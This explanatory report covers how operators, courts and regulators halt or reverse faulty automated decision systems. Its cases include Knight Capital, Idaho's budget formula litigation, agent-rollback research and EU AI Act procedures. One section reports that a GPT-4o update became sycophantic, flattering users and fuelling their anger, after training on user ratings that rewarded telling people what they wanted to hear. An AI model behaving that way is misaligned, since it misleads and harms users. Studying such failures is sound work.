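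In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program and reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. It installed the code on a few servers at a time but missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. Installing the code in stages did not reveal the mistake, because the orders that used the switch did not arrive until the program opened on 1 August.

When trading began that morning, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. Incoming orders still had the switch turned on, so those servers began running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades involving 397 million shares.

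Knight had no procedure for halting the router, and the SEC concluded that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it grew at a steady rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have prevented almost 90% of it. Staff can disconnect a system knowing only that its orders are wrong, but a rollback works only if they have correctly identified the cause. Rehearsing the removal of the new code while orders still used the switch could have exposed the danger.

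Knight also had a limit and warnings that it could have used to stop trading automatically. The account where the unexplained shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, and nobody acted on them. The SEC thought a second person checking the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the agency's first case under its rule on brokers' market access (SEC, 2013).

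### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI successfully rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Its tests had failed to detect that the update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

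OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users.

Those results were weak evidence because OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial also used such ratings to judge the new version. A model that tells people what they want to hear can score well in both training and the trial. An automatic rollback tied to the ratings would probably not have been triggered either. A benefits agency could have the same problem if it adjusts its software to cut spending and then judges the new version by how much it saves.

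By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm while the faulty model was still running. On Monday, OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Free users got the old version back first, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that appears in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Some users therefore had the faulty version for four or five days.

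OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behavioural problems even when the metrics are good. It also planned to let some users opt in to an early trial and said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance, and it admitted that its release notes had included too little information about the changes.

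### What AI agents can undo

Restoring an old model changes what the system will do next but does not reverse what it has already done in other software. This matters most for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files, sending messages and making payments. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own working memory, which an operator can always return to an earlier point, from the outside world, which can be only partly restored. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls rollback the "rarest capability" and finds that reversing effects on outside systems is rarer still.

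The simplest method is to restore a saved state. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's working memory and files together each time the model makes a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can return to an earlier point with a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks built by the researchers, this raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. On an existing benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

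A partial restoration can be worse than none. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the agent's memory but not its files, the two no longer matched, and success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate without rewinding. Restoring both but leaving out the note about the failed attempt also did worse than not rewinding, with a 51.2% success rate.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs and estimated that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. An AI model classified the runs, so these figures are approximate. One agent, asked to get information from a colleague in a simulated company, renamed its own chat account after the colleague and waited for a reply that never came. Restoring the agent's state would have left the account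 with the wrong name.

To undo changes in other systems, an operator needs *compensating actions*. Programmers pair each step with one that reverses it, such as a refund for a payment. If a task fails, the software reverses the completed steps, starting with the most recent. The idea comes from database research in the 1980s. *POLAR* (2026) describes two recent versions for agents. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the reversing steps when it plans the task. STRATUS records its actions, and a separate agent undoes them. Reversing steps written by a language model may contain mistakes, so an operator should test them beforehand.

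Some actions cannot be reversed. A benefits agency can restart a payment that its AI agent stopped, but it cannot unsend the letter telling the claimant that the payment had stopped. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions beforehand by whether software can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorization for those it cannot reverse at all.

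Another option is to delay irreversible steps. Chen, Dong and colleagues (*Cordon*, 2026) built and tested a system that lets an agent work on a temporary copy of the files and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. Cordon checks the whole task before releasing anything. This catches problems that no single step would reveal, such as an agent reading a log that contains a password, summarizing it and then preparing to post the summary in a group chat. In 45 risky tasks, Cordon stopped every harmful effect before release, while existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues chose the tasks to contain this kind of risk, so the success rate in ordinary use may be lower. Tasks also ran about a quarter faster, but that figure excludes the time people spent on approvals, which could be the main delay in an agency that asks staff to approve every letter. Cordon can record a message after releasing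 it but cannot take it back.

A breakdown during a task can also lead an agent to repeat an action. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated a lost confirmation, in which a payment goes through but the agent never receives the receipt. An agent that tries again will pay twice. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of tasks under normal conditions. After a lost confirmation, agents that simply retried recovered in 21% of the cases where they could otherwise do the task, and 58% of all trials ended with a duplicate action.

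The most effective remedy was for the receiving service to recognize repeated requests by a reference number and ignore them. When every service did this, recovery rose to 97%. Changes that a fault interrupted halfway were much harder to repair. On four such tasks, simple retries never succeeded, and checking the outside system's state first succeeded 26% of the time.

If an operator uses an emergency stop to cut off all agents at once, some will be halfway through a change and may repeat or corrupt it when they restart. A stop procedure could immediately block new tasks, let short steps finish, and list unfinished work for people to check before anything restarts. When the agents are doing serious damage, the operator should still cut them off without waiting for steps to finish, and repair any problems this causes afterward.

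### Repairing the system without destroying the evidence

A careless rollback can erase the best evidence of what went wrong. If an agency overwrites the faulty version, auditors cannot run old claims through it again, and people who were wrongly refused may struggle to prove why. The operator can usually act quickly and still preserve the evidence if it first stops sending cases to the system, then copies it, and only then makes repairs. An operator with two installations can disconnect the faulty one and leave it intact for investigators.

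The copy should contain the complete package, including settings and all switch positions. Investigators also need logs of each case's inputs, outputs and the system version used. Staff will use these logs when they reopen individual decisions. The operator can calculate a *hash* of each file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone edits the file, and give it to an outside party. The operator must also suspend automatic deletion, such as Anthropic's 30-day limit for Fable 5 traffic. The logs can contain sensitive personal data, so the operator should restrict who may open them.

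The logs also have to cover the software around the model. Wang and colleagues found that a model supplier's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 failed agent runs from one public collection. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human reviewers blamed a different agent for most of these failures. If a supplier runs the model, the operator can save only its own records and has to ask the supplier to preserve the rest.

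The European Union's AI Act makes preservation a legal duty for providers (roughly, the developers) of systems it classes as high-risk after a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights. Under Article 73(6), as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 72 AI Act*, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But until it has told the authorities, it may not carry out any investigation that "involves altering the AI system concerned in a way which may affect" a later evaluation of the causes.

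Lawyers could argue about whether this bar covers an emergency rollback. It refers to investigations, which suggests that a provider may repair the system before informing the authorities, but the same paragraph treats corrective action as part of the investigation, which suggests the opposite. A provider can avoid the problem by disconnecting the system, saving a copy and sending the authorities a short notice before rolling back, all on the same day. The Act allows an incomplete first report and does not require the provider to wait for permission. The ordinary reporting deadlines of two to 15 days do not allow it to delay the notice if it wants to alter the system sooner.

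Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). Amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the main duties for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* does not include Article 73 in the part of the Act it lists as postponed. However, that part includes the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the bar will probably have little effect on the systems concerned until those rules apply.

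## Asking a court to halt or reverse the system's decisions

When an operator will not stop a system and no regulator steps in, the people affected can ask a court to intervene. American judges can do so within days, long before anyone outside the agency using it has examined the software. Little evidence is available at that stage, so plaintiffs often begin with something easier to prove than a fault in the code, such as a letter that cut a person's care without giving a reason.

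### The American procedure

A temporary restraining order (TRO) covers the first days of a case. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue one without hearing the operator. The plaintiff must show in a sworn statement that irreparable harm will occur before the operator can respond, and the plaintiff's lawyer must explain any attempt to notify the other side. Such an order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it.

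A preliminary injunction comes next and can last until the court decides the case. The judge must give the operator notice and a chance to oppose it. Both sides rely mostly on written declarations because there is no time for a full exchange of evidence.

The Supreme Court set out the test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute about whales and naval sonar. A plaintiff must show four things:

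- The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
- The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardships favours the plaintiff.
- The order is in the public interest.

Some courts let greater harm make up for a weaker case, as in Posner's formula. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepts "serious questions" about the merits if the balance of hardships tips sharply towards the plaintiff. It applied this test in *M.R. v. Dreyfus* (2011), a case about home care in Washington State.

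### The four factors when the system is opaque

Likely success is the hardest factor to show, because the operator holds the code, the data and the test results. Plaintiffs can avoid needing that evidence by challenging how the agency adopted the system or explained its decisions. They can also compare outcomes before and after a change, or quote the agency's manuals and emails. If they need the code, they can ask the judge to order early disclosure, with a confidentiality order to protect trade secrets.

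Irreparable harm depends mainly on what people lose. A court can award back pay years later, but it cannot make up for help with eating or washing that someone has already missed. In *M.R. v. Dreyfus*, Washington had cut hours of home care by an average of 10% per person to save money. The state used a scored assessment to place each person in one of 17 groups, which determined their hours. A trial judge refused to block the cut, but the Ninth Circuit reversed, in an opinion it later amended, because less care put the plaintiffs at serious risk of having to move into an institution. The plaintiffs challenged the budget cut and did not have to show that the scoring was wrong.

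Lost money usually does not count as irreparable harm, because damages can replace it. Judges make exceptions for people who need the money immediately for food or rent, and some also do so when no court could award the money later. Federal courts generally cannot order a state to compensate people for past losses, because the Eleventh Amendment protects states from such claims. This immunity can therefore strengthen the case for stopping a state's software early.

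A delay in suing weakens a claim of urgency, which is unfair to people who did not know that software had decided their case. A plaintiff in that position should tell the judge when they found out and why they could not have known sooner.

Courts usually consider the last two factors together when the government is the defendant. An agency will argue that a pause would cause backlogs and expense, so plaintiffs do better if they can point to a working fallback. The balance has also shifted in the government's favor. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has lately tended to treat any order blocking a government policy as an injury to the government. Several lower courts have relied on that idea when refusing or narrowing injunctions.

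### Bonds and appeals

Rule 65 requires the plaintiff to post security, in an amount the judge considers proper, to cover the defendant's losses if the order was wrong. The stapler distributor in Posner's case posted $5 million, which people who depend on public benefits could never afford. An injunction in Idaho restored about $30 million of care a year, so a bond covering two years would have been about $60 million.

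Judges often require only a token bond from such plaintiffs, or none, and can excuse even states from posting one. In *State of New York v. Administration for Children and Families* (2026), a federal judge in Manhattan required no bond when ordering the government to restore several states' access to childcare and welfare funds. The White House, however, told agencies in March 2025 to ask for security when someone seeks an injunction against them.

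The bond also usually limits what a wrongly restrained defendant can recover. When there is no bond, a public agency bears the losses from an order that should not have been granted.

Either side can appeal immediately against the grant or refusal of a preliminary injunction, but normally not against a temporary restraining order. The deadline is 30 days, or 60 if the federal government is a party. The injunction stays in force during the appeal unless a court suspends it, which requires the operator to make a strong showing that it will win the appeal and that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The appeals judges largely defer to the trial judge's findings of fact and weighing of the harms.

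### K.W. v. Armstrong

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for institutional care. Each year an assessor interviews the person and fills in a form, and software uses the answers to calculate a budget that caps the person's services. According to the Ninth Circuit's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), 3,288 people were in the program in July 2013.

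The formula starts with a fixed amount, called the constant, and adds or subtracts money for each answer. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before further adjustments.

In July 2011, the state's Department of Health and Welfare changed the formula. It reduced the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, gave the other answers new weights, and stopped counting whether a person needed help with mobility. Many budgets fell that autumn, by as much as 42% according to the plaintiffs' complaint, which Courthouse News reported. Because the other amounts changed too, budgets did not all fall by the same 55% as the constant.

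The department's letters gave the new figure but no reason for the change. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*, the department refused to release the formula, calling it a trade secret. The ACLU is a civil liberties group whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs.

Twelve people sued on 18 January 2012 and asked for a temporary restraining order the next day. Judge B. Lynn Winmill granted it on 3 February. On 12 March, with both sides' agreement, he issued a preliminary injunction that required the department to "restore and continue" the services in each plaintiff's plan from before July 2011. The department could not reduce those services based on the new budgets until it had sent a court-approved notice and offered a fair hearing.

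The department then proposed a notice with the calculation attached. Winmill rejected it that August because it did not explain why a person's budget had changed. The notice showed claimants this year's calculation but not which changes since last year had caused the cut.

The injunction protected only the named plaintiffs at first. In May 2013, fourteen months later, their lawyers asked the court to extend it to everyone in the program, and Winmill did so in March 2014. Other participants therefore waited two years longer than the plaintiffs for the same protection.

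### The 2015 appeal

The department argued on appeal that calculating a lower budget took nothing away, because the person still had to propose a plan of services and could appeal. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because, in practice, the budget capped what the plan could contain. The department also argued that nobody was entitled to more than the current year's budget. The court answered that a state cannot reduce a right by pointing to its own procedure for reducing it. People can use this reasoning to challenge any system that reassesses them every year.

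The Eleventh Amendment did not prevent the court from restoring services, because the injunction raised budgets only from the date of the order and paid nothing for care that people had already missed. A fast order is especially valuable against a state because a federal court may be unable to compensate people for the months before it.

All three judges agreed on those points. They disagreed about whether they could also review Winmill's rejection of a newer draft notice. The majority said they could not, because the injunction would have been necessary anyway until the department sent a proper notice.

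Judge Richard Clifton dissented on that question. He reasoned that if the draft was adequate, the violation was ending and there was no good reason to extend the injunction to everyone. He warned that the majority's approach would tempt an agency to send a new notice without consulting the court and then ask the judge to lift the injunction, since the agency could appeal immediately if the judge refused. That would be a bad incentive, because a second faulty letter to thousands of claimants could cause more confusion than the first.

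The ACLU of Idaho estimated that the restored care was worth about $30 million a year for a class of about 4,000 people. That averages $7,500 per person a year, though some people would have lost far more than others. The estimate comes from the winning side and does not prove that all the restored care was needed.

### The ruling on the formula

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ruled on the formula itself in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), four years after the lawsuit began. Judge Winmill found that the formula's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits and violated their right to due process.

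The department started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Many others had missing data or identification numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The software used 733 records, or about 21% of the original set, and one region was substantially underrepresented among them because its record-keeping had changed.

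The department's own staff estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of people too little. Before the department abolished manual reconsideration, staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, although people with a strong case were presumably more likely to ask. The department knew it should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so, and on legal advice it had stopped testing and improving the formula during the lawsuit. An injunction should therefore explicitly allow the operator to keep testing the system.

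Winmill gave the department 90 days to submit plans for improving and regularly testing the formula. The parties then settled, aiming to have a new tool by 2019. Until it arrived, people could keep a budget from before the disputed formula if that budget was higher.

The department never began using the new tool. It missed a June 2022 court deadline, partly because it chose to wait out temporary federal funding rules. The publisher of the assessment the department had picked refused to let claimants see the user's manual. When the court ruled that claimants must have access to it in some cases, the publisher stopped working with Idaho. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (D. Idaho 2025), Winmill held the department in contempt and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

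That September, Idaho was still choosing another assessment, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The court had protected people's care fairly quickly, but Idaho still had no sound replacement after more than 13 years of litigation.

### Rulemaking, outcomes and restored records

*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) shows how plaintiffs can win by challenging the way an agency adopted an algorithm. In 2016, the department began using an algorithm to set hours of home care, which nurses had previously set using their own judgement. Seven disabled people, whose hours fell by 43% on average, argued that the department had not given the public the notice that state law requires for a new rule. A state judge barred the department from using the algorithm to cut their care, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order.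 The plaintiffs did not need to prove that the algorithm's assessments of anyone's needs were wrong, but an agency can fix this kind of defect by readopting the same algorithm with proper notice.

The plaintiffs in *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020) relied on release rates. Immigration officials in New York used software to assess whether people they arrested were likely to flee or endanger others. From 2013 to June 2017, officials released about 47% of those the software rated low-risk, but over the next two years or so they released only about 3%. A federal judge found that officials were probably applying a policy of detaining almost everyone and ordered them to consider each person individually.

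The comparison was persuasive because it included only people with the same rating, so a rise in arrests of dangerous people could not easily explain the drop. A similar order would be harder to get today because the Supreme Court ruled in *Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez* (2022) that lower courts cannot issue class-wide injunctions against the way officials carry out certain detention laws.

In the 2025 disputes over foreign students' records, the operator reversed its decisions before the judge ruled. Officials checked nearly 1.3 million students against a national crime database, ABC News (2025) reported. The check first produced 16,000 matches, later reduced to about 6,400, according to KION, and the Department of Homeland Security ordered staff to end some students' records merely because of a match. One student's match came from an old speeding ticket. Another suspected that hers came from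 a dismissed shoplifting charge, but her letter did not say which record officials meant, according to a 2026 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

Judge Jeffrey White in California granted one student a temporary restraining order the day after the student asked for it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*. The government then restored the students' records while it worked on a new policy for ending them, but White still issued a preliminary injunction in May. He found irreparable harm because the students did not know whether officials would cancel the records again, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration from terminating international student visas* (2025). Reason noted that the restored records still showed the earlier terminations.

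Other judges disagreed about whether harm continued after the records were restored. White's view seems better where the operator's promise lasts only while it drafts a new policy. An agency that wants to avoid an injunction could make a binding promise to keep the restored decisions in place until the case ends.

### What counts as the status quo

Judges often describe a preliminary injunction as a way to preserve the status quo. Because a new system may have been running for months by the time someone sues, courts usually take the status quo to be the last state of affairs that nobody contested. Otherwise, an operator could protect a disputed system by installing it quickly. In Idaho, the status quo was the service plans from before July 2011, even though the new formula had been in use for about seven months when the judge first acted.

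Returning to the old method is harder when the operator has dismantled it. The Idaho order avoided this problem by restoring each person's earlier services, so nobody had to reinstall the old formula. But those services go out of date as people's needs change, and restoring them does not help a new applicant who has no earlier plan. For applicants, a plaintiff might ask the court to order the operator to have trained staff make the decision or to keep the old formula available.

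American courts are also more cautious about orders that require action than about orders that forbid it. The Ninth Circuit, for instance, requires the law and facts to clearly favour a plaintiff who asks for a mandatory order. Yet the two kinds of order can have the same effect. "Restore her 40 hours of care" requires action and "do not give effect to the decision that cut her hours" forbids it, but both leave her with 40 hours.

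Lawyers therefore try to write requests as prohibitions. White's student order barred the government from imposing any adverse legal effect caused by a cancelled record, or reversing a restoration without the court's approval. Judges can consider what an order would do, however it is worded, and they issue mandatory orders when the case is strong. The Idaho injunction required the department to restore services and prohibited it from cutting them again.

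The order must also be worded precisely. White's first order appeared to bar officials from arresting the students for any reason. The students' lawyers conceded that they had never wanted this and had omitted the qualification by mistake. In *Doe v. Trump* (N.D. Cal. 2025), White rewrote that part to allow arrests based on new information unrelated to the cancelled records. An order against a decision system should likewise name the kind of decision it covers and leave the operator free to act on independent evidence. An order to "stop using the algorithm" is too vague if staff can still fill in the same form and apply the same cap by hand.

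### Who is protected after *Trump v. CASA*

Before June 2025, a single plaintiff could sometimes persuade a federal judge to block a policy for everyone in the country. That month, in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.*, six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. A judge may still do whatever is necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief, even if other people benefit incidentally.

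An individual may find it hard to use that exception against software, because an operator that can exempt named people by changing a setting will argue that the judge can fully protect the plaintiffs while the system keeps deciding everyone else's cases. The exception is more useful if the plaintiffs cannot be separated from other people, for example because the software ranks people against each other for a limited number of places.

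According to *In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni, 2026), *CASA* still allows class actions, remedies under the Administrative Procedure Act, and lawsuits by associations and states. Sohoni argues that the Trump administration has consistently presented the decision as much more restrictive than it is. The ruling also doesn't affect state courts, because it concerns the powers of federal courts, so a case like *Ledgerwood* could proceed as before.

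A class action suits software well because a court can certify a class when the defendant has treated all its members in the same general way, such as by applying one formula to 4,000 people. Plaintiffs can ask for provisional certification at the start to avoid a delay like the two-year gap in Idaho. In a later Idaho case about HIV treatment, a judge granted provisional certification and widened a temporary restraining order from five patients to everyone affected in the state, according to the HIV Justice Network's *Idaho immigrants regain HIV treatment access through legal ruling*.

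Plaintiffs suing a federal agency can also ask for a stay under 5 U.S.C. § 705, part of the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 705 lets a court postpone the effective date of an agency's action or "preserve status or rights" until the case ends. The second power matters for software already in use. The court may go only as far as necessary to prevent irreparable harm, and plaintiffs must identify a definite agency action, such as a decision to adopt a scoring rule. Section 705 does not apply to state agencies or private companies.

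The student case tested this route two months after *CASA*. The government asked White to limit his order to the named students. He refused because the students' claim rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Supreme Court had not decided what relief that law allows. The order still protected students nationwide in June 2026.

The Congressional Research Service counted 34 cases in which courts issued nationwide injunctions against the second Trump administration before *CASA*. A year after that decision, the injunctions in 14 of them were still in effect, and two more had become injunctions for nationwide classes. Courts issued nationwide injunctions in another 16 cases during that year. The slower pace may reflect *CASA*, but the president also issued fewer executive orders, and some plaintiffs probably chose class actions or § 705 stays, which this count generally leaves out.

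On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Barbara* that the executive order on birthright citizenship at issue in *CASA* was unconstitutional. The ruling ended that dispute but did not restore the universal injunction. A lawyer who challenges a federal decision system should therefore still ask for both a provisional class and a § 705 stay, in case a higher court rejects one of them.

### England and France

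English courts require less evidence at the start. Under *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), the claimant need only show that there is a serious question to be tried. The judge then considers whether damages would adequately compensate the claimant if the court refused the order, and the defendant if the court granted it. If that doesn't settle the matter, the judge weighs the balance of convenience and may prefer to keep things as they are.

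In return, the claimant normally gives an undertaking to pay the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. Unlike an American bond, this promise usually has no fixed limit. Courts can accept a promise of little value from a poor claimant, or require none. They give considerable weight to the public interest in letting an authority carry out what looks like a valid law or policy, so a challenge to a government system usually has to be stronger than the basic test requires.

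In France, a person who asks an administrative court to annul a decision can also ask an urgent applications judge to suspend it. Article L. 521-1 of the Code of Administrative Justice requires urgency and an argument that creates serious doubt about the decision's legality. The applicant does not have to post a bond. The judge can suspend even a refusal and order the agency to reconsider, which helps people applying for a benefit for the first time.

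In France, a fully automated administrative decision about an individual is generally void if it does not state that an algorithm produced it. A missing statement can help the applicant by creating serious doubt about the decision's legality before anyone has seen the code. The losing side cannot bring an ordinary appeal, but it has 15 days to ask the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to review the ruling on points of law.

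| | Strength of the case | Harm or urgency | Cost if the order was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Likely to win, or in some courts serious questions | Irreparable harm is likely | Plaintiff pays up to the bond, which may be zero |
| England | Serious question to be tried, often more against public bodies | Damages would not be enough; balance of convenience | Claimant pays under the undertaking, unless excused |
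| France | Serious doubt about legality | Urgency | No security from the applicant |

The French test is probably the most convenient of the three for a claimant who cannot examine how the system works. The English test requires less proof, but the risk of paying damages may deter people who have savings or a house to lose.

### Protection that needs no judge

Some laws suspend a harmful decision as soon as the affected person objects. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. The Court declined to extend this requirement to Social Security disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), so the protection depends on the program.

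A Medicaid agency, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes, must normally send notice at least ten days before it cuts or ends a service. Under 42 CFR 431.230, if the person asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, the agency generally has to continue the service until the hearing decision. If a ten-day notice spends four days in the post, the person has six days to understand it and ask for a hearing. If the agency suspects fraud, it can shorten the notice period to five days.

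If a person misses the date but asks for a hearing within ten days after the cut, the agency may choose whether to restore the service. It normally has to restore the service if it failed to give the required notice and the person asks for a hearing within ten days of receiving a notice.

The most serious gap for decision systems is that the agency may stop the service before the hearing decision if the hearing establishes that the only issue is federal or state law or policy. The agency could use this exception when a new formula lowers everyone's hours, by arguing that the formula is policy and that nobody disputes the facts. A claimant can respond that the software used wrong information about them or misapplied the rule, but that is hard to do without an explanation of the result. People harmed by a faulty formula may therefore need to go to court because the fault affects everyone.

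If the person loses the hearing, the agency may also try to recover the cost of the continued services. Continuing services doesn't help new applicants, who have no existing services to keep. Many people cannot appeal alone. Almost 39% of participants in Idaho's program had no legal guardian or conservator, and a service coordinator told the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho that none of her clients could manage an appeal without help.

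In Germany, an objection or lawsuit against a burdensome decision normally has suspensive effect under section 80 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, meaning that the authority may not enforce the decision while the challenge is pending. The person does not have to prove urgency or a likely fault in the software. They usually have one month to object, or a year if the authority did not properly explain how.

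The exceptions cover many of the decisions that authorities are likely to automate. Objections do not suspend demands for taxes and public charges or, under section 39 of Book II of the Social Code, cuts in basic income support for jobseekers. An authority can also order immediate enforcement of other decisions if it gives written reasons why the public interest or another party's interest requires it. In all these cases, the person can ask a court to suspend the decision.

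Suspensive effect is also little use to someone whose first application the system refused, because suspending a refusal does not produce a payment. That person has to ask a court for an interim order granting the benefit. Where suspensive effect does help, it protects only people who object. If software wrongly cuts 3,000 people's payments and 200 of them object in time, the authority can keep enforcing the other 2,800 decisions.

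## Using European AI and data protection powers

A regulator's order can protect everyone a system decides about, including people who never object or sue. Regulators in the European Union can issue such orders under two laws. The AI Act sets out a detailed procedure for restricting dangerous systems, but as of December 2026 most of its rules for decision systems do not yet apply. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets authorities stop a system from using personal data, which they have sometimes done within days.

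### How an authority restricts a system under the AI Act

Each EU country must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, a body that checks whether products are safe and lawful. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, the procedure starts when this authority has "sufficient reason" to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority does not need proof to start, but it must then evaluate whether the system complies with the Act.

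If the authority finds a breach, it must tell the company or agency responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system. It can allow at most 15 working days, or less if another EU product law sets a shorter period. If the response is inadequate, Article 79(5) requires the authority to take provisional measures, which can restrict the system or ban it from the national market. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, and passes on the company or agency's arguments.

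The other states and the Commission have three months to object. If none objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other states must restrict the system too. If a state objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified within six months of the notification, according to Springlex's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure* (2024). The Commission can require every member state to restrict the system or make the first state lift its measure. The deadlines are 30 and 60 days instead for practices that Article 5 of the Act bans, such as some forms of social scoring.

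Suppose a company launches benefits software in January 2028, when the rules for such systems will apply:

| Step | Time limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The authority opens an evaluation | None | 1 March 2028 |
| It finds a breach and demands correction | None for the evaluation | 4 September |
| The time for correction runs out | At most 15 working days | 25 September |
| The authority restricts the software and notifies the others | No fixed number of days | 26 September |
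| The measure counts as justified if nobody objects | 3 months | 26 December |
| The Commission decides if somebody objects | 6 months from notification | 26 March 2029 |

In this example, the software keeps deciding claims for almost seven months after the evaluation opens. The evaluation takes six months, and Article 79 does not limit its length. A "provisional" measure under the Act is slower than a preliminary injunction because the authority must first find a breach. The measure is provisional mainly because the other states and the Commission can still challenge it.

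An authority can shorten the wait by acting on the first clear breach, since Article 79 lets it demand correction during the evaluation. If a developer cannot produce the technical documentation the Act requires, the authority could start the 15-day correction period in the first week and keep investigating whether the software discriminates. This resembles the American lawsuits that began with a defective letter rather than a fault in the code.

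One country's measure can extend across the EU if nobody objects within three months. A sound measure can then protect people in every member state without a new investigation in each, but a mistaken one can also spread if the other authorities are too busy to read the file.

### Dangerous systems that comply, and the duty to act first

An AI system can meet the Act's requirements and still hurt people. For example, a diagnostic program might pass its tests but miss tumours at a hospital with older scanners. Under Article 82 (Springlex, *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk*, 2024), an authority can require the developer or operator to remove the danger within a period the authority chooses. The authority must evaluate the system and consult the national body that protects fundamental rights, but it does not have to find a breach. The Commission then decides whether the measure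 was justified, but has no fixed deadline for doing so. Article 82 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

The Act also requires developers and operators to intervene before any authority does. Under Article 20, a developer with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system presents a risk, the developer must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. After a serious incident, Article 73(6) requires the developer to take these steps without spoiling the evidence.

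Article 26 goes further by requiring operators to suspend use of a high-risk system, and inform the developer and the authority, if they have reason to think it may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. This duty applies even if no outsider has found a fault. However, the operator judges its own evidence, and an agency without a working fallback has a strong incentive to find that evidence unconvincing. The duty may still matter later, when a court or regulator examines at what point the agency had reason to stop. Internal legal warnings like those in the Robodebt and Dutch childcare cases would help establish this.

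### What applies in December 2026

The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as deciding on benefits or screening job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments.

| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
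| Articles 79 and 81: provisional measures and the Commission's decision | Apply since 2 August 2026, but only against breaches of rules already in force, mainly the Article 5 bans and the transparency duties |
| Article 82: dangerous systems that comply | Applies on paper, but has little to work on until the high-risk rules begin |
| Articles 20 and 26: duties of developers and operators | Do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028 |
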